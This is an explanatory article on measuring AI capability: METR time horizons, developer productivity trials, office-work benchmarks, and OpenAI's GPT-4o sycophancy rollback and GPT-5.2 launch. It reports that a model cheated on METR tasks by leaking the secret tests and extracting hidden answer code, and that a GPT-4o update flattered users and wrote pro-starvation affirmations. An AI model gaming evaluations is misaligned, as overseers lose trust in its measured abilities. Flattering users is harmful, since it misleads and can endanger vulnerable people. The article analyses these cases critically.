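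A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance would have a success rate much higher than 50%, but a task's length isn't enough to identify its group.

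### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues calculated that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than the horizon of any single model. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the growth rate will stay about the same.

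The choice of tasks still affects the rate. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while the first GPT-4's fell by 35%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two calculations used mostly the same models. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

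Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in the middle of the scale. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

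### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks need little background knowledge, since the people it times have never seen the code before. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from one of METR's own projects and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. On the four issues they could compare, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. This took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts.

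METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the ratio from those four issues held generally, a task that METR lists at four hours would take the project's own developers between 13 and 48 minutes.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a job "messy", such as a limited resource that has to be rationed, mistakes that can't be undone, or surroundings that change during the work. Each task got one point per feature. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

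After controlling for task length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. It's unclear what this implies for very messy work. A research paper with 12 points is almost 9 points above the average task, so the same trend would lower the success rate by more than 70 percentage points, but a straight line fitted to tidy tasks probably doesn't hold that far out. The researchers also chose features they expected to give AI trouble, which may exaggerate the effect.

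Progress was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by around 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is decent evidence that a little mess doesn't stop progress, but even the messier half is tidy compared with a research project.

Time horizons can be very different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. According to METR's January note, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. The note also mentions a set of freelance programming jobs whose prices should have reflected the hours involved but didn't predict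 whether a model would succeed, and the note's author doesn't know why.

Companies sometimes advertise how long a model kept running, which is different from its time horizon. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had worked for over seven hours, while METR put the model's time horizon at 86 minutes. METR's figure is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so neither number can be worked out from the other.

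### Where the tasks ran out

METR can locate the 50% point only if the set includes enough tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

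Shortly afterwards METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which changed the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. In a March analysis, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

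In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model's careless mistakes on easy tasks had made its horizon longer because the formula allows almost no failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the best-fitting curve flatter, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

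The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it calculates that only 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction would shorten those models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. On long tasks, often more than half of the people METR timed didn't finish, and leaving out their attempts makes the tasks look shorter, which biases the horizons downward.

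On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The next attempt ran into cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

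| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The usual rule assumes that the model would have failed if it hadn't cheated, while counting the attempts as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review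 didn't change its conclusions.

Longer tasks would fix part of this, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many qualified people would have to leave their jobs to do it. As of October 2026, the chart that Nguyen and Fithian analyse still ends with Mythos.

### Timing developers at work

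In 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI helps people finish real work sooner. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Since every developer worked under both conditions, differences in their skill can't explain the result.

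Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR considered the developers' misjudgement of their speedup a more solid finding than the better-known slowdown. In a post on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) says it would rather people took away that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI". The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

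METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

Selection bias was a bigger problem than the wide intervals. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. The experiment only works if developers are willing to do some of their tasks without AI. Those who would lose the most by giving it up have the most reason to stay away, or to leave out the tasks best suited to AI.

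Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 5% on the other half, and that all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 22.5%. If the developer submits only the second kind, METR will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully it randomises. METR thinks that the AI tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, and that the real effect could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the study. It is changing the study's design.

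### Why the results can all be right

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and developers who used it were slower on tasks that often took about an hour. This can happen when writing prompts and checking answers takes too long. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, an AI gets it right half the time, and the developer does it by hand whenever the AI fails. If writing the prompt and checking the answer takes 10 minutes, the average time is 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, which saves a third. If it takes 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes with the same success rate, and the developer would have been faster without AI.

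A time horizon leaves out those minutes because nobody has to read the model's work. METR makes the same point in its January note. To turn a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

METR's pilot with 18 issues from two of the trial's projects gives some idea of how much time this can take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate of 38% was close to what its time horizon would predict for issues that took the developers 78 minutes on average, so getting the main function to work was apparently no harder than in METR's usual tasks. But METR's *Research Update* estimates that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each reviewed patch fit to merge, including patches that had failed the tests. That leaves 36 of the 78 minutes, so developers would have lost time if they spent longer than that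 giving instructions, waiting, and working out what the model had done.

The trial's developers also knew their projects very well, which makes AI look less useful because there is less time for it to save. This may explain less than it seems to. If the developers had been 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, their tasks would have counted as many hours long on METR's scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have passed the tests far less often than it did. The pilot was too small to settle this.

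Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

That extra activity could be wasted effort, or it could have gone into larger releases, better testing or projects that nobody has published yet. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to ship, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much. Downloads depend on whether anyone wants the software, which writing it faster doesn't change. METR's trial measured the time spent on tasks that developers had already chosen, so it would miss any extra projects they took on because AI had made them easier to try.

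## Office work: GDPval and the harder tests that followed

METR's time horizons and developer trials mostly cover software, where automatic tests can check at least part of the work. A sales quote or a legal memo has no such tests. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark for office work in which professionals compare an AI's finished product with one made by a person in the same job.

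### Choosing the jobs and writing the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, among them manufacturing, health care, finance and government. Within each sector, it looked for the "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total earnings. It had the model GPT-4o label every task in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital, with more weight on tasks that workers do often or consider important.

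A job can therefore qualify even if two fifths of it happens away from a computer. GDPval tests only the digital part.

GDPval's tasks were written by people with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each writer turned work from their own career into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished work, which OpenAI calls a deliverable. Reviewers went over each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 tasks and bases its headline scores on them. Half of those 220 take a professional five hours or more.

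### From a preference to a percentage

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of the public tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The manager gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The deliverable is an Excel file.

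OpenAI has another professional from the same occupation grade the AI's quote. The grader receives the request, the files and two unlabelled quotes, one by a person and one by the AI, then decides which is better, or calls it a tie, and explains why. Graders consider structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy. They took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task.

Each model attempts each task three times, and three people grade every attempt, so each task gets nine verdicts. Suppose the first AI quote gets two wins and a tie, the second gets a win, a tie and a loss, and the third loses all three comparisons. The model then has three wins, two ties and four losses. Its "win or tie" rate on this task is 5 out of 9, or 56%, and its outright win rate is 33%. The model's score is the average over all 220 tasks.

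In this example, the AI scored above 50% even though it lost more often than it won. Two equally good workers would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties. If 20% were ties, each would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. So a model exactly as good as the professionals should score 50% plus half the percentage of comparisons that graders call ties.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the experts in 47.6% of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half the tasks", then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version of the paper.

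The comparisons were only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style of the work, and some models had recognisable styles. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have let them affect the grades.

### How often the graders agree

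To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it ranges from 0 for a win and a loss to 1 for identical grades. The first quote in the example has two wins and a tie. Its three pairs of graders have agreements of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 67%.

Across the whole public set, the expert human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, about 21 points more than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

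OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. That is about five points below the 71% agreement between human experts, a gap equal to a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The automated grader agreed less with people when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI made the grader public but still recommends using human experts.

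This kind of disagreement between graders affects the overall score less than the result on any single task. With nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, OpenAI has 1,980 comparisons per model, so random differences mostly cancel out. Adding comparisons doesn't remove the effect of a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for tidy formatting.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert preferred the AI's version. In another 29% or so, the expert considered the AI's work bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In the remaining ratings, roughly half of the total, the expert found the AI's work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

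### The paper's limits and a launch post's claim

Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval has no tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Each task is a single request that contains all the context, with no chance to ask questions. They acknowledge that people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is and where to find the information.

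GDPval also tested how much the detail in its requests matters by cutting them to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, and it struggled most with working out the missing context.

GDPval's analysis of speed also counts the time a professional needs to review the model's work and redo it by hand if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. But its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 minutes for the review, and 61% of 404 minutes for redoing the work. The total is 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times faster with GPT-5 than without it. With the older GPT-4o, the professional would have been slower.

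In the later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement". They add that nobody should use the results to justify hiring, firing or pay decisions.

In its December 2025 launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI called the model its first to perform at or above a human expert level, citing wins or ties against professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Brand and Burnham split this score into 50% wins and 21% ties, which leaves 29% losses. Graders preferred the model's work more often than the professional's, so the claim holds for these deliverables. OpenAI also described the tasks as well-specified, which reflects one of the GDPval paper's main limits.

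The phrase "human expert level" still suggests more than GDPval can support. GDPval tests almost none of an expert's ability to find out what a client really needs or notice that last month's figures contradict this month's, though employers value both. Its score also did not reflect the decline in GPT-5.2's prose.

GDPval may also be getting easier because a model that can search the web can now look up events that had not yet happened when professionals did some of the tasks. According to Brand and Burnham, more than half of the tasks involve research, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025.

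### Work that a client would accept

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, published a much harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include architectural plans, product animations, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the average price was $633.

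Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. An overall judgement avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what evaluators think a client would accept, since no real client sees the work.

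Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. The best AI agent at launch, Manus, passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Many failures were also obvious, such as an 8-second video where the brief asked for 8 minutes. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

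The latest results are much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Earlier coverage, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, so the Center seems to have revised the figure.

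Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models tested had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this criticism improves the results. It doesn't report how an older model would do in the new setup, so readers can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% is due to the models.

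Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 avoids most of this problem, because both ran in the new setup. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. It had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for Opus 4.8, but the Center set it higher because Fable 5 costs more per word, and so that most projects could finish.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until the agent's pass rate for four older models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the agent passed 18.8% and the humans 8.33%. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help track relative progress.

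One project shows how an automated judge can miss bad work. The task was to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. To notice that the picture wasn't made from the model, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at it from several sides. Current AI agents are weak at operating such programs, so when they act as judges they are likely to miss the same kinds of errors they make when doing the work.

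The Remote Labor Index has several things that GDPval lacks, including real commissions, long projects and a standard based on payment. But the AI doesn't have to search for context, because the brief and files contain everything it needs. The researchers also excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business, but much less realistic for office employees.

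### Finding the relevant files

Other tests hide the necessary information among irrelevant files. One of the first was APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law, each in a simulated workplace with duplicate files and unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham report a best score of 30% in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%. They also point out that Mercor used AI models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less like ordinary work.

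Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark of 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Nearly 2,000 source files contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. People who had worked at firms such as Google and McKinsey spent months building the tasks, which require work such as financial models and board presentations.

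Artificial Analysis grades each deliverable against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, some of which cover requirements that appear only in the source files. It also compares models' deliverables in pairs, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation, and combines all three results into one rating. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating and passed the most criteria, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

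Artificial Analysis recorded which files a model needs for each criterion, so it could check whether trouble finding context explained the low scores. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the request itself, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Missing context explains only part of the low scores, because these models also failed about 45% of the criteria that required no files. The 15-point drop may not be entirely due to the search either, since criteria that draw on more files may also be harder in other ways.

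Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. Elo ratings only measure how models perform relative to each other, not how many tasks they fully solve. The 3% therefore describes the best model of June, and the current leaders may score well above it.

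SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on computer chips, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO, a business website, reports that the benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, finance and law, and allows eight hours per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis argues that GDPval skips this search, which takes up much of the time in real jobs. It also criticises the 71% agreement between GDPval's graders.

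The overall score is an equally weighted average of eleven fields. If Opus 5.5 was among the models with zeros in finance and law, it must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine. SemiAnalysis also notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, security and alignment. A refusal caused by a filter is an obstacle for the user, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. Under30CEO doesn't explain what a model has to do to pass a task, so it's hard to judge how strict a standard the 12% reflects.

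### Who makes the tests

Most of these organisations have some commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval grades, although it published results in which a competitor's model came first. Companies that sell training data, such as Scale AI and Mercor, benefit if tests show that models still have a lot to learn. Fourteen data companies supplied the tasks for GDPx, and some of them may benefit in the same way.

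SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis have ties to the companies whose models they rank. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a website with data on the speed and cost of running AI models, lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that trust its figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in November that it had partnered with Google DeepMind to launch another office-work benchmark. There is no sign that it favoured Google in AA-Briefcase, where two of Google's models did worse than their general ranking suggests. Still, Artificial Analysis keeps the scored tasks in AA-Briefcase private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria are fair.

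### How the scoring rule changes the result

The best scores on these tests range from 3% to 74%. The tests differ in their tasks, the models they evaluated, and how they define success.

| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers the AI's work to a professional's | 60% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| GDPval | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
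| Remote Labor Index | The work is as good as the professional's and a client would accept it | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Each criterion counts separately | About 40% to 55%, depending on the files needed (strongest group of models) |
| AA-Briefcase | The work meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) |

The two GDPval rows describe the same deliverables from the same model, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from ties. Ties can also change how far apart two models seem. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.2 by 10 points on outright wins but by 3 points on wins and ties combined, because graders rated more of the standard model's work as ties.

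Counting every usable deliverable as a success would have raised GPT-5's score much more. Its win rate was 39%, but the second group of experts considered only about 29% of its losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. That is about 18% of all its deliverables, so roughly 80% would count as usable. That figure is probably too high, because nobody re-examined the winning deliverables, some of which may also have had serious faults.

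Scores on the Remote Labor Index are lower when measured by the dollar value of the projects completed instead of their number. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched, but according to Mazeika and colleagues, those projects were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The projects it passed were mostly the cheaper ones.

Requiring a model to meet every criterion has the largest effect. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average, but its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the model improves to 95% per criterion, its average partial-credit score rises by 5 points, while its chance of meeting all 20 triples to about 36%.

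Some test-makers choose a rule between these two. *DAYJOB*, a test with 50 tax assignments from Surge AI, another seller of training data, passes an attempt that meets 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts. A strict rule makes sense for a tax return, where one wrong figure can lead to a penalty. But failing a whole market overview over one missing detail that a client might not care about would understate how useful the document is.

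### What a low score means

Very low scores on these tests don't show that AI models can do almost none of the work. Artificial Analysis reports no human scores for AA-Briefcase, so it's unclear how well people would do under the same rules. An experienced consultant might also miss one of the requirements buried in the Slack messages. In METR's study of code patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer's work might not match the first one's either.

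Low scores have also risen fast. The best result on GDPval rose from 47.6% in September 2025 to 74% in December. On the Remote Labor Index, it rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, though partly because of the better setup. If a test requires every part of a long task to be right, small improvements in reliability can turn many near misses into passes, as in the example with 20 criteria. A score of 3% or 12% is therefore a poor guide to how long a test will stay difficult.

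By the same arithmetic, a sudden rise in a strict score can exaggerate a model's improvement. The score may triple when the model makes half as many mistakes, which is still a large improvement. A model that completes 16% of freelance projects fails the rest, so someone has to check all of its work unless the client can tell in advance which projects will succeed.

The length of a job doesn't help much with that prediction. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index weren't lower on projects that took people longer, so METR's time-horizon method doesn't work there. A model may finish digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

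Brand and Burnham expect that people would still have work to do even if an AI system scored perfectly on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or APEX-Agents. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what to delegate and checking the results, much as programmers who use coding agents already do.

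## Writing and manner: GPT-4o in April 2025 and GPT-5.2

Office tests such as GDPval grade prose only as one part of a finished document. Much of what users notice in a chat assistant is how its answers read, and OpenAI misjudged this in two releases in 2025. In April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users even though it had done well in the company's tests. In December it released GPT-5.2, which had record scores in several fields. The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had got the model's writing wrong.

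### How an update made ChatGPT flatter people

AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate it, so that its answers look better without being better. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the April update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts.

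The cause lay in how OpenAI trains these models. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate a model's answers. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

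OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to sell candles. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.62. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers tie at 40%. The mixture can therefore teach the model to flatter even when both signals carry useful information (a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong).

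### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly about harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

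The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It chose to trust the positive results over a few testers' unease, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

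The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the training reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but flattering answers can do well on those too.

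A small test also misses rare harm. If one user in 10,000 gets a dangerous reply in a given week, a test with 10,000 users would contain about one case, and nobody would notice it in an average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean about 50,000 cases that week.

It's harder to say how much the testers' unease should have counted. They turned out to be right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that then cause no trouble. If such false alarms happen with most updates, a vague bad feeling is poor grounds for stopping one, but if they're rare, OpenAI ignored a good warning.

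### The rollback and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

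OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Willison (2025) found this explanation relatively thin, and compared the fuller explanation of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would now treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up facts) as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, add an optional trial phase for volunteers, and note known limitations with even minor updates. The promise to act on testers' impressions is the one that would have stopped the April update, but it's also the hardest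 to check from outside because OpenAI doesn't say how strong an impression has to be.

In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the model, wasn't yet part of its launch process. In December it published emotional-reliance scores for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length, scored 0.955, up from 0.785 for its predecessor. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, scored 0.938, slightly below its predecessor's 0.945.

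### The numbers at GPT-5.2's launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 under what it called a "code red", while competing hard with Google and Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, described a code red to Fortune (2025) as a way to set priorities and decide what can wait. She also said it had brought more resources to ChatGPT in general.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) ends with 40 rows of scores in eight groups: professional work, coding, factuality, long documents, vision, tool use, academic questions and abstract reasoning. None of the rows measures how well the model writes. The table below lists some of the abilities that were scored alongside those that weren't.

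| Ability | What OpenAI offered at launch | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval, wins or ties) | 70.9% | 38.8% (GPT-5) |
| Coding (SWE-bench Pro) | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 100% | 94% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Answers without factual errors, with web search | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Technical writing | "clear improvements", no score | none |
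| Translation | "clear improvements", no score | none |

The factuality row comes closest to measuring prose, because false statements make an essay worse, just as clumsy sentences do. OpenAI reported 30% fewer answers with errors and said this would help people with research and writing. That figure applies when the model can search the web. Without search, the share of answers with errors fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative drop of about 6%. Other AI models checked the answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that those models may make mistakes.

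The examples and customer quotations had the same slant. OpenAI showed a staffing spreadsheet, an ocean-wave simulation, a labelled circuit board and a travel complaint. It quoted the chief executives of Windsurf and Triple Whale, who praised the model's coding and tool use. OpenAI wrote that in everyday chat, users should find the model more structured, more reliable and "still enjoyable to talk to".

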